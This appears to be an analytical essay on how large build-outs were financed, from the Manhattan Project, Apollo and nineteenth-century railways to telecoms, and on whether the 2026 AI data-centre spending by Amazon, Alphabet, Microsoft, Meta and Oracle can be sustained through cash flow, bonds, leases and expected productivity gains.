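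Building the bomb by 1945 took more than money, because every other war programme needed the same steel and machinery. The Manhattan District (1947), the army organisation that ran the project, recorded in detail how it got them. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry during the war, rated programmes by urgency. Each project's purchase orders carried its rating, and manufacturers had to accept rated orders and schedule them by rating. The board also rationed steel, copper and aluminium, and could order a factory to produce one item before another.

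Officials at first gave the bomb project the same general priority rating as other war construction, to avoid attracting attention. But from 26 September 1942 the project could give a top rating, AAA, to any individual order that needed it. It also obtained hundreds of special directives to move its orders forward. By one estimate that Wellerstein cites, the project used more than half of the army's construction labour in 1943, and Oak Ridge alone drew about 1 per cent of the country's electricity.

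A state can use priority orders to raise the supply limit for one project by making other buyers wait, which no company can do with money alone. These orders do not add to the national supply, so their effect depends on how much other users can give up. The bomb project needed only a small share of the supply of most things. A project that needed most of the world's advanced chips would gain much less from priority.

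### Why governments paid, and why they stopped

Three governments considered building an atomic bomb in 1941 and 1942, and their decisions depended on both whether they could afford it and whether they thought it worth the cost. British scientists concluded that a bomb was possible and that the United States or Germany could afford to build one, but Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project* that Britain lacked the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival. German army officials also judged a bomb feasible, but they decided against a major effort because it was expensive and risky and they expected to win the war before it could be ready.

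The United States had the means to build an atomic bomb, and fear of a German one made Roosevelt willing, but Wellerstein thinks the country could easily have decided not to build one. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, was sceptical until British scientists changed his mind, and Roosevelt approved the full programme apparently after consulting only a very small circle. A slower process involving more people might well have delayed the programme or led to its rejection.

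Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) projects about $105 billion for Artemis, NASA's present moon programme. Artemis has lacked the urgency that rivalry and prestige gave Apollo at its start. In April 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space, President Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviets to a moon landing.

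Strong language from a president does not guarantee high spending. Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s the "moral equivalent of war", yet federal spending on energy technology research peaked at 0.1 per cent of GDP. Stine points out that the threat was economic rather than military and that the programme's goals sometimes conflicted. The programme also depended on private customers to buy the results, whereas the government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the moon rocket. AI falls in between, because governments want it for defence but most of the buyers are private.

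A government's willingness to spend can disappear quickly. American defence spending fell from 42 per cent of GDP in 1945 to 7 per cent in 1947. Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Part of the later decline was planned, since developing rockets costs more than flying them, but support had also weakened. Apollo Explorer reports that by 1966 many Americans believed they had already won the space race, while the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes were competing for the same taxes. Apollo's own budget was almost untouched, and the cuts fell on its planned successor. In 1973 NASA told Congress that Apollo had achieved its objectives and needed no more money.

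Nuclear weapons spending lasted much longer because the rivalry had no set end point. After the Korean War began, the U.S. government expanded production so fast that in 1953 alone it committed almost as much to weapons materials as it had spent on the Manhattan Project. The stockpile grew from about 1,400 bombs in 1953 to more than 24,000 in 1961. In 1957, the head of the Navy thought 720 warheads on submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, but the United States already had almost six times that number.

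A government that sees AI as a race to one decisive system might sustain the spending for only a few years, as the United States did with Apollo. If it expects to keep needing new models to match a rival's, the closer precedent is the US nuclear arsenal, on which spending averaged more than 1 per cent of GDP for half a century.

### Overruns and delays

The first estimate for the Manhattan Project, covering 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. By the end of 1942, Vannevar Bush was asking Roosevelt for $400 million, and the project eventually cost about $2 billion. In the summer of 1944 it was spending $100 million a month, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, with no assurance of a bomb before the end of the war. K-25, a uranium plant that alone cost $512 million, still lacked a suitable porous barrier, which it needed to work. The government kept paying because stopping would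 have risked a German bomb.

Apollo reached the moon on the schedule Kennedy had announced. The Planetary Society says this was partly because Apollo got its money when it needed it, whereas most later NASA programmes did not and fell behind schedule. When a space project is short of money early on, hard problems stay unsolved and the total cost rises.

These are two famous successes, so they are weak evidence of how often large public projects go wrong. Better evidence comes from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), in which Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the final costs of 258 railways, bridges, tunnels and roads with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Nearly nine in ten cost more than the estimate. The average overrun was 28 per cent after inflation: 45 per cent for rail, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20 per cent for roads. Estimates had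 not improved in 70 years, so the researchers suspected that promoters were understating costs to win approval.

*What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2004), by the same researchers, used this sample to test whether public ownership causes overruns. It found no simple advantage for private owners. State-owned companies had the worst record on bridges and tunnels, but ordinary public bodies did no worse than private firms. The researchers concluded that whom a project's managers must answer to matters more than who owns the project. Delay was a clearer cause. Each extra year between the decision to build and completion added about 4.6 percentage points to the overrun.

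Transport projects are an imperfect guide to data centres, which consist of many copies of the same halls, racks and chips. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Gardner report an average cost overrun of 1 per cent for solar farms, which builders assemble from identical panels, and 120 per cent for nuclear power stations. A government that ordered standard data centres from experienced builders could reasonably hope for overruns closer to those of solar farms. If it set up a new organisation and insisted on secret, hardened sites, it would take on much more of the risk that made the Manhattan Project five times as expensive as planned.

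Overruns also affect how much a government is willing to spend in total. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, because its expected cost had risen from $4.4 billion to around $11 billion. The government had already spent about $2 billion on it. The full $11 billion was less than 0.2 per cent of one year's GDP, so the country could easily have afforded it, but with the Cold War over, too few members of Congress still thought the collider was worth the money.

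## How much have private investors put into a single build-out?

In 1847 British investors put £44 million into building railways. That was 7.3 per cent of the country's GDP, about eighteen times the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) bases the figure on modern reconstructions of the Victorian economy. It covers one year's investment by a whole industry of many separate companies.

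Private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied nearly all the money for the railways. The British government could hardly have done the same in peacetime. Its budget was about £50 million a year, and it owed about £800 million, or 160 per cent of GDP, from its wars with France. More than half of its tax revenue went on servicing that debt. In 1814 it had spent £107 million, over a third of GDP, on fighting Napoleon. Railway promoters often argued that a country able to afford that could afford railways too.

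### British railways in the 1840s

Railway investment rose from 1 per cent of GDP in 1844 to 5.2 per cent in 1846, peaked in 1847, and was still 5.7 per cent in 1848 and 2.5 per cent in 1850. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness gives a total of about 40 per cent of GDP for 1841–50. Odlyzko's yearly figures add up to £180 million, about a third of an average year's GDP in that decade, or 3.4 per cent a year.

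Investors paid for their shares in instalments. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) describes a typical £20 share, which required a £1 deposit and then further payments, known as "calls", as construction went on. Share prices peaked in mid-1845, but spending kept rising for another two years. By then the companies had spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

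Most shareholders did badly. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had once traded at £120, were worth £20 by the end of 1849. The lines cost more to build and run than promoters had expected and attracted less traffic. Between 1845 and 1850 the capital invested in British railways rose 2.8-fold while revenue doubled, so revenue before running costs fell from 6.9 to 5.2 per cent of capital.

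The investors had some reason for optimism, because an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, had paid off. Investment peaked at about 2 per cent of GDP and share prices crashed, but the finished lines then earned good profits. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) presents that boom as a counterexample to the idea that speculative manias always end in losses.

Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new railway line during the mania of the 1840s, and the companies built roughly half of it. British railways carried 73 million passengers in 1850 and 1.1 billion in 1900, while the network only tripled in length, according to UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018). But Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts (2009), in *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?*, find that the major companies generally earned less than their cost of capital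 after the mid-1870s. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked three historians of bubbles about the comforting view that Britain at least got its railways, and they were less sanguine.

### American railroads in the 1870s

Published figures for the American railroad boom vary widely. The financial historian Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, gives a peak of $400 million a year in the early 1870s, nearly 5 per cent of GDP. A popular table by the investor Tunguz gives 6 per cent. A chart by the fund manager Vanguard shows about 1.3 percentage points, because it measures only how much the share of GDP rose after the boom began.

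The underlying investment estimates come from the economist Melville Ulmer. For years before 1910, he had company accounts for only about one year in three, and he filled the gaps using the miles of track in operation. Ulmer (1954), in *The Nature and Limitations of the Data*, therefore calls the yearly figures rough approximations and uses five-year averages instead. His average for 1870–74 is $318 million a year. National product averaged about $7.8 billion a year, so railroad investment was about 4 per cent of it. The estimate for 1871 alone is $420 million, or 5.9 per cent, which probably explains the 6 per cent in the popular table. Investment probably averaged about 4 per cent over the five years, with a peak of perhaps 5 or 6 per cent.

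Bonds paid for more than three quarters of American railroad construction, and European investors bought many of them. A railroad has to pay interest on its bonds even when it has no traffic, so this boom ended much more abruptly than Britain's. By the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends. The Franco-Prussian War had disrupted European lending. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific Railroad, but by the beginning of 1873 he had found only $14 million. He used his bank's deposits to keep the project going. In September 1873 the large New York banks stopped lending to him and his bank closed.

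Within two years a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and a depression followed that lasted until 1879, according to Virginia Tech's *U.S. Railroad Construction, 1860-1880*. The five-year average of investment in Ulmer's *Long Cycles* (1954) fell by nearly two thirds, to $113 million a year around 1877. It later recovered and fell again, in what Ulmer calls "towering waves". The tracks stayed in use, and their benefits went far beyond the bondholders. A study by Hornbeck and Rotemberg, summarised by the Washington think tank ITIF (2020), estimates that American GDP would have been 25 per cent lower in 1890 without railroads.

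### Electricity and telecoms

Electrification was a slower build-out. Around 1907, American investment in all transport and utilities other than steam railroads was about 2 per cent of GDP, so investment in electricity alone was smaller. From 1923 to 1930, electric utilities, telephone companies, tramways and local bus lines together invested between 1.2 and 1.6 per cent of GDP a year. Utilities raised money by selling shares and bonds, often through holding companies that borrowed heavily to buy other utilities. One of the biggest, built by Samuel Insull in Chicago, collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small shareholders, but its power stations kept running.

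Situational Awareness puts American telecoms investment from 1996 to 2001 at nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars, or roughly 1 per cent of GDP a year. Tunguz, an investor rather than an economic historian, estimates 1.2 per cent for 2000, which is consistent with the multi-year total. Ahamed's figure of nearly 5 per cent is much higher because it covers all information technology, including office computers.

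New long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost about $100 billion, according to Odlyzko. Telecoms companies raised the money from shareholders, bondholders, banks and their own equipment suppliers. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, when it was doubling about once a year. Most of the fibre at first carried no traffic, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Later owners bought fibre cheaply and used it for many years. European carriers had also paid governments about €100 billion for 3G licences, but those fees were for the right to use radio frequencies and did not fund any construction.

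| Build-out | Peak share of GDP in a year | Main source of money | Outcome for investors | What stayed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1844–50 | 7.3% | Individual shareholders | Heavy losses | About 4,000 miles of new line |
| US railroads, 1865–73 | 5–6% (4% over five years) | Bonds, many sold in Europe | A third of bonds stopped paying interest | Most of a 70,000-mile network |
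| US electrification, about 1900–30 | Below 2% | Utility shares and bonds | Large losses in holding companies | Power stations and grids |
| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | About 1.2% | Shares, bonds and loans | Heavy losses, many bankruptcies | Fibre and ducts |

### Why the total can grow so large

Railways accounted for half of all British investment in 1847. Nobody had to approve that total, as a government would if it were paying for the whole project. Each investor in 1845 only had to believe in one railway, but together they drew on the savings of the entire country.

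Competition can push total investment above what the industry as a whole would choose. *Managerial failure in mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) argues that established railways promoted new routes and bought other companies to defend their positions. Shareholders lost a great deal, but they might have lost more if their company had not expanded while its rivals did. Ahamed sees the same incentive in AI, where a company may know that the industry is overinvesting and still think it has to keep up.

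The same lack of central control makes a private boom fragile. No one can order investors to continue until the network is finished, as the American government did with the atomic bomb when costs rose fivefold. How quickly the spending stops depends on how the money was raised. British railway shareholders had already committed to meet future calls for payment on their shares, so construction continued for years after they lost confidence. American railroads had to keep selling new bonds, and construction stopped when they could no longer find buyers.

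### How much of this was private?

British railways received almost no public money, but they could not have been built without the state, because each company needed an act of Parliament to force landowners to sell. In most other countries, governments also helped to pay. The United States gave railroads well over 100 million acres of public land, which they could sell or borrow against, and lent government bonds to the companies that built the first transcontinental line. In India, the colonial government guaranteed British shareholders a return of 5 per cent, so taxpayers bore much of the risk.

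Land grants did not always satisfy lenders. The Northern Pacific had one of the largest, but the Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would underwrite American railroad bonds only if the US government guaranteed them, which Congress would never have agreed to do. A guarantee costs a government nothing at first, and it can raise a company's financing limit by far more than a grant with the same eventual cost.

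Cities and states helped electric utilities in a different way, by granting them local monopolies and regulating their prices, which made their income predictable enough to borrow against. This arrangement left out customers who were expensive to reach. Only about one American farm in ten had electricity in 1935, when the federal government began lending money for rural lines.

The British figure of 7.3 per cent is the best evidence of what private investors will finance without subsidy, because the American figure includes projects that investors might have refused without public land or loans.

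### What one owner will risk on one asset

Far less money goes into any single project. The London and Birmingham Railway, a 112-mile trunk line that one company built in five years in the 1830s, cost about £5 million. That was roughly 1 per cent of a year's GDP and about a tenth of all British railway investment from 1835 to 1841. Odlyzko notes that the Panama Canal, the largest American transport project relative to the economy, also cost 1 per cent of GDP when the federal government completed it in 1914.

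A private French company had already spent about 1.4 billion francs, roughly 5 per cent of a year's French GDP, on the same canal. It failed in 1889 with the canal unfinished, and about 800,000 investors lost money. Cooke's $100 million plan for the Northern Pacific came to about 1.2 per cent of American GDP. Ahamed compares it to over $1 trillion today by scaling it to the world economy, but the same share of American GDP would be closer to $400 billion. Private investors have sometimes backed a single asset worth more than 1 per cent of GDP, but two of these three companies could not raise enough to finish on their original plan.

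Modern companies have been more cautious. The Gorgon plant in Australia, which liquefies natural gas for export, cost about $54 billion, up from an estimate of $37 billion when Chevron and its partners approved it in 2009. Chevron owned a little under half, and ExxonMobil and Shell a quarter each. A consortium of private and state-owned companies shared the cost of the first phase of Kashagan, an oil field under the Caspian Sea, which came to around $50 billion. Soon after production began in 2013, leaking pipelines shut the field for three years.

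The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost about £9.5 billion by the time it opened in 1994, roughly twice the original estimate. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher had insisted on private finance, so the operating company, Eurotunnel, borrowed from more than 200 banks and sold shares to the public. It could not service its debts, and its lenders eventually wrote off a large part of them. The two governments still refused to pay for construction, but they extended Eurotunnel's right to run the tunnel from 55 years to 99.

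Companies share ownership to avoid staking everything on one site. Gorgon, one of the most expensive private projects in history, took about eight years to build and cost an average of $7 billion a year. That was about 1 per cent of what the oil and gas industry was spending on exploration and production, around $700 billion a year. The London and Birmingham took 10 per cent of its industry's investment. If those two cases are any guide, an AI industry investing $1 trillion a year might put $10–100 billion a year into its largest site. This is a very rough range for acquisition cost, and the budget for one training run would be much smaller.

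A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $40 billion, which is close to what Gorgon or Kashagan cost, and takes much less time to build. AI spending is also unusually concentrated. Ahamed attributes most of it to five large technology companies and two model developers, whereas 350 companies shared the American railroad boom. A single AI company can therefore account for a much larger share of its industry's investment than a typical railroad could.

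### Chips wear out much faster than tracks

At $1 trillion a year, AI investment would be about 3 per cent of American GDP, and matching the British peak of 7.3 per cent would take about $2.2 trillion. But this comparison ignores how much faster servers lose value than railway track. Ulmer estimates that American railroads in the early 1870s lost only $70 million of value a year to wear, or 1.6 per cent of what their track and equipment was worth, so nearly four fifths of their investment was a net addition to the network. Servers that last four years lose an average of 25 per cent of their original cost each year. If the AI industry kept spending $1 trillion a year, with two thirds going on servers and networking equipment, all of that two thirds would go on replacements from the fifth year onwards.

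Long-lived assets also give demand time to catch up. *Long-Term Trends* (Ulmer 1954) finds that American railroads had $15 of capital for every dollar of annual output in 1882 and $3.70 by 1917. A line must be finished before it can carry trains, and many builders planned for towns that did not yet exist. In Britain, railway revenue doubled between 1850 and 1860, while invested capital grew by only 42 per cent. If tracks had lasted only four years, those laid in 1847 would have worn out before most of that traffic arrived.

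A shorter asset life greatly increases the yearly payments on a loan. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6 per cent interest and has to repay it in equal yearly instalments before the asset wears out. Over 40 years it pays about $660 million a year. Over four years it pays $2.9 billion a year, more than four times as much. An investor in chips therefore needs strong revenue almost at once, because a two-year delay that a railway might survive could use up half the chips' life.

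Falling prices weaken the objection. If a dollar buys 37 per cent more computing each year, replacing a four-year-old chip with the same amount of compute costs 28 per cent of the chip's original price. An owner who wanted to keep the same capacity would spend about 7 per cent of the original cost a year, which is still more than four times the railroads' rate. But the saving helps only if customers are content with the old capacity. When rivals use cheaper chips to train larger models, a developer has to buy more compute to stay competitive.

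Investors can end a mistake sooner when the assets are short-lived. British railways earned poor returns on their capital for decades, whereas a company that buys too many chips can stop replacing them after a few years. The railway record may therefore still be a fair guide to how much investors will put into AI in one or two exceptional years, when confidence and available savings matter most. It is a much weaker guide to what they can sustain for a decade, because an AI industry has to raise most of the money again every few years.

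The buildings, land and electrical connections of an AI data centre would outlast a crash, and a later owner could buy them cheaply, as happened with fibre after 2001. That owner would still have to buy new chips, which cost about twice as much as everything else on the site.

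## How much are companies spending on AI compute now, and what could stop them?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals their full-year forecasts at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. These figures are company-wide investment, not training budgets.

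| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Forecast for 2026, as of January | Forecast for 2026, as of October | October forecast as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | 0.4% |
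| All four | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so they need to spend another $205–225 billion by the end of December to meet the October forecasts. Holding that pace through 2027 would cost $820–900 billion. Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion.

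Only Microsoft lowered its spending forecast in October, by $5 billion. It had the money but could not spend it in time. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, pointed to late deliveries of capacity from other firms and said that demand still exceeded supply.

### Why the totals differ

The market researcher TrendForce expects much higher spending of $957 billion in 2026, 106 per cent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It counts nine companies, adding Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the four above. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts Oracle's 2026 capex at $65 billion. Subtracting that and the first four companies' spending from TrendForce's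 2026 total leaves about $160 billion for the Chinese companies and any differences in definition. The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects the first four companies, Oracle and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, to spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026).

Spending totals also differ because some include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit, while others count only cash. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion for Amazon's third quarter includes these leases. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, gives $75.9 billion, probably without them. The gap is far wider for Microsoft. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that Microsoft spent about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2025, whereas Wachter and Wachter take $19.4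 billion from its cash-flow statement for the same months.

Wachter and Wachter's 2025 total of $381 billion for five firms also uses Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years, which ended in the middle of 2025, so comparing it with calendar 2026 overstates the growth in spending. Oracle's reported capex leaves out chips that its customers buy and install in its data centres. TrendForce attributes part of the increase in 2027 to higher equipment prices, as EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports, so some of the extra money buys no extra compute.

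American GDP in 2026 is about $31.5 trillion, so Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are each spending a larger share of it than the Manhattan Project did at its peak, and Meta is spending about the same share. But the companies' capex is worldwide, and not all of it is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Fitzgerald says over 73 per cent of Amazon's third-quarter capex went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), though his dollar figures come to 65 per cent.

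A rough estimate of AI spending subtracts what the companies spent before the boom. The four companies and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and should reach about $795 billion in 2026. If warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services still take $155 billion, AI accounts for $640 billion, or 2 per cent of GDP. If a quarter of that went to sites abroad, the American part would be 1.5 per cent. That is a larger share than telecoms investment reached at its peak in 2000, but well below what the railways reached.

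TrendForce expects its nine companies to raise their spending by 60 per cent in 2027. If they did the same in 2028, they would spend about $2.4 trillion that year, which is more than 7 per cent of American GDP and close to the British railway peak of 1847. This comparison overstates the American share because the nine include Chinese companies, but it suggests that growth has to slow down within a few years even if everything goes well.

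### Paying from the companies' own cash

The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the drop came in the last quarter, since the figure for the twelve months to June was still $150.6 billion. Another quarterly drop of that size would make the total negative. Between July and September, only Microsoft earned enough to pay for its capex, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Advisor Perspectives says the hyperscalers' total was already negative by the second quarter, but it is probably referring to that quarter alone or to a wider group of companies.

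Amazon's capex now exceeds the cash from its operations. The operations generated $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, 29 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Capex, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, rose 82 per cent to about $211 billion. As a result, free cash flow fell to minus $42.4 billion, from $14.8 billion a year earlier.

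If Amazon's operating cash grows by 29 per cent again, it will reach about $217 billion in the year to September 2027, enough to pay for all of its recent capex. Amazon needs outside money because its spending is still growing. If it held capex flat, it could probably do without that money in about a year. Wachter and Wachter estimate that capex will instead rise to $285 billion in 2027, which would leave a gap of nearly $70 billion.

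Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet's third-quarter capex was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow. Its free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, according to Kataria (2026) in *Alphabet postQ*. A European Commission fine and a stock of Google's AI chips that Alphabet was preparing to sell also added to the third-quarter shortfall. Alphabet still raised more than four times the $9.1 billion shortfall by selling $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes. It will need some of that money soon, because its forecast implies capex of $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter.

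### Borrowing, leasing and sharing the cost

Bonds are the largest outside source of money so far. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, which implies a market of roughly $3.8 trillion a year. Covering Amazon's $70 billion gap would take less than 2 per cent of that market. If the six companies in S&P's count tried to borrow their whole $1.3 trillion for 2027, they would need about a third of it and would very likely have to pay much higher interest.

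The Bank thinks this borrowing may already be helping to push up interest rates around the world. Higher rates matter less for chips than for longer-lived assets, because most of each payment on a short loan repays the sum borrowed. On a $10 billion loan repaid in equal yearly instalments over four years, a rise from 6 to 8 per cent adds only about 5 per cent to each payment. On a 40-year loan for a railway, the same rise would add 26 per cent.

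Companies can also use data centres without paying for them up front. Meta owns 20 per cent of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion. It has committed about $8 billion, its partners must provide the other $33 billion, and it will start paying rent on the sites in 2028 and 2029. By March 2026 Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier. Oracle asks some customers to pay in advance or bring their own chips. Alphabet had provided or made available over $70 billion of guarantees and similar support for other firms' data centres and power supplies, including the kind of backing that helped finance Anthropic's chips.

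These arrangements reduce the cash a company needs today, but they add to what it owes later. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The total of $1.08 trillion is more than five times its capex for 2026, and the payments run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Its purchase commitments had nearly tripled in six months, from $332 billion in March.

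The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and commitments total slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit as well as debt. Adding it to capex forecasts would count some spending twice, because many of the purchase commitments will become capex when the equipment arrives.

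Commitments on this scale make a sudden stop less likely, much as British railway construction kept going after share prices fell because shareholders still owed instalments on their shares. They also make a mistake more expensive, because a company that has agreed to buy five years of deliveries may have to keep paying for them out of falling revenue.

### What profits would justify the spending?

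Wachter and Wachter, one an economist at the Wharton business school and the other an investor, published their paper in June 2026 through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They warn that the five largest American spenders "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately" with their capital spending. They then ask how much more productive AI must have become for the investment to make sense.

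Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output is

Y = z^(1−α) K^α,

where K is its capital, z is its productivity and α, set at one third, determines how much output depends on capital. Each year some capital wears out and companies add new investment. Very occasionally, productivity in the AI sector jumps by a fixed factor, which the paper calls a boom.

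A company keeps buying equipment until one more dollar of it earns just enough to pay investors and replace what wears out. The paper assumes a required return of 15 per cent a year and depreciation of 25 per cent, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. After a jump in productivity, the existing equipment earns more than that, so companies want more of it. In the model, the amount they want rises by the same factor as productivity, so we can infer from the size of the investment how large a jump they think has happened.

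The calculation starts from 2022, when the five firms invested $155 billion. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, at 25 per cent a year, they owned $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 the paper has them investing $2,452 billion. In the simplest version of the model, they first replace the usual $155 billion, then expand their capital at once by a factor g, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Matching the total to $2,452 billion gives

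g = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

On these assumptions, the firms end up with about $1.67 trillion of capital. More than half of the $2.452 trillion replaces worn-out capital, and only about $1.05 trillion adds to what they had. Most of the investment actually comes late in the period, so less of it has had time to wear out. The true expansion is therefore larger and would take a more than 2.7-fold jump.

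The result does not depend much on the forecasts. October's guidance for 2026 and S&P's forecast for 2027 are both higher than the paper's figures, but using them raises the factor only to about 2.9. How long the equipment lasts matters more. If buildings and power connections last twenty years and servers last five, average depreciation falls to 15 per cent and the factor falls to 2.2.

Wachter and Wachter also repeat the calculation for each company as if it had no rivals. Amazon needs its AI productivity to rise by a factor of 2, Meta by 2.5, Alphabet by 3.1, Microsoft by 3.6 and Oracle by 6.1. Oracle had very little capital before the boom, so its investment is by far the largest relative to its earlier business.

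If the extra $1.05 trillion of capital has to earn 40 cents on the dollar, the five firms together need about $420 billion more profit a year before depreciation. About $260 billion of that would replace equipment, and $157 billion would be the investors' return.

Missing that target would not by itself bankrupt a company. A company fails when it cannot pay its lenders, and it can keep paying them for years while earning well under 15 per cent. Amazon, for example, can draw on profits from retail and its older cloud services. The model cannot show when bankruptcy becomes a danger, because it includes no debt and sets no limit on how much money companies can raise. The warning about bankruptcy is therefore a reasonable inference from the size of the spending rather than a result of the model. In the paper's discussion, firms that overestimated the boom would see their share prices fall, then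 miss interest payments and "perhaps" go bankrupt.

The method also relies on the companies' judgement, because it measures the productivity gain that managers expect, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. Managers can be wrong together, as they were about fibre-optic networks in the 1990s. They can also overinvest because each expects to win most of the market.

For the years after 2027, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent probability of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029, and the same probability of a further one in 2030. They choose 50 per cent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The prospect alone makes investment attractive, since a company wants its equipment in place before a jump. In 2028 the five firms would want almost $3 trillion of capital instead of $1.67 trillion, without yet knowing whether either jump would come.

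| Further jumps in 2029–30 | Probability | Yearly AI investment afterwards | Total addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion | 5% |
| One | 50% | $1,186 billion | 20% |
| Two | 25% | $3,192 billion | 58% |

With no further jump, yearly investment falls to about 40 per cent of the paper's $1,090 billion estimate for 2027, because the firms own as much equipment as they can use profitably and only replace it as it wears out. The willingness limit could therefore cut spending by more than half even if every company could still borrow.

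The paper puts the probability of a further jump at 4 per cent a year after 2030. It derives this figure from share prices, which are high enough to imply that dividends will grow by about 7 per cent a year in the long run. This step is much weaker, because it applies the whole stock market's growth rate to the AI sector alone.

### Order books and warnings

The companies answer doubts about profit by saying that customers are buying everything they build. AWS revenue grew 39 per cent in the third quarter, its fastest rate in nearly five years. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48 per cent. Google Cloud grew 82 per cent in the second quarter (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and 103 per cent in the third (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds,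 which comes to over two million a year, and that customers took the capacity almost as fast.

Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years. "We can fund this plan," he told analysts. Reaching $1 trillion from the present rate of $184 billion a year would take annual growth of 40 per cent over five years, or about 18 per cent over ten.

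Signed orders support him. The backlog, the value of contracted services a company has yet to deliver, stood at $578 billion for AWS in September, 鲍 reports. Earlier in the year it was $627 billion for Microsoft's business customers, $553 billion for Oracle and $460 billion for Google Cloud. These orders total about $2.2 trillion, nearly three times what the four companies and Meta will invest in 2026.

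Profits are rising too. AWS earned $17.8 billion of operating income in the third quarter, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier, and Google Cloud earned $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion. Their combined increase is worth about $56 billion over a full year, more than a third of the extra $157 billion that the NBER model's assumptions require from all five firms. Some of the increase comes from ordinary cloud services, but its size makes it unlikely that the investment is earning nothing.

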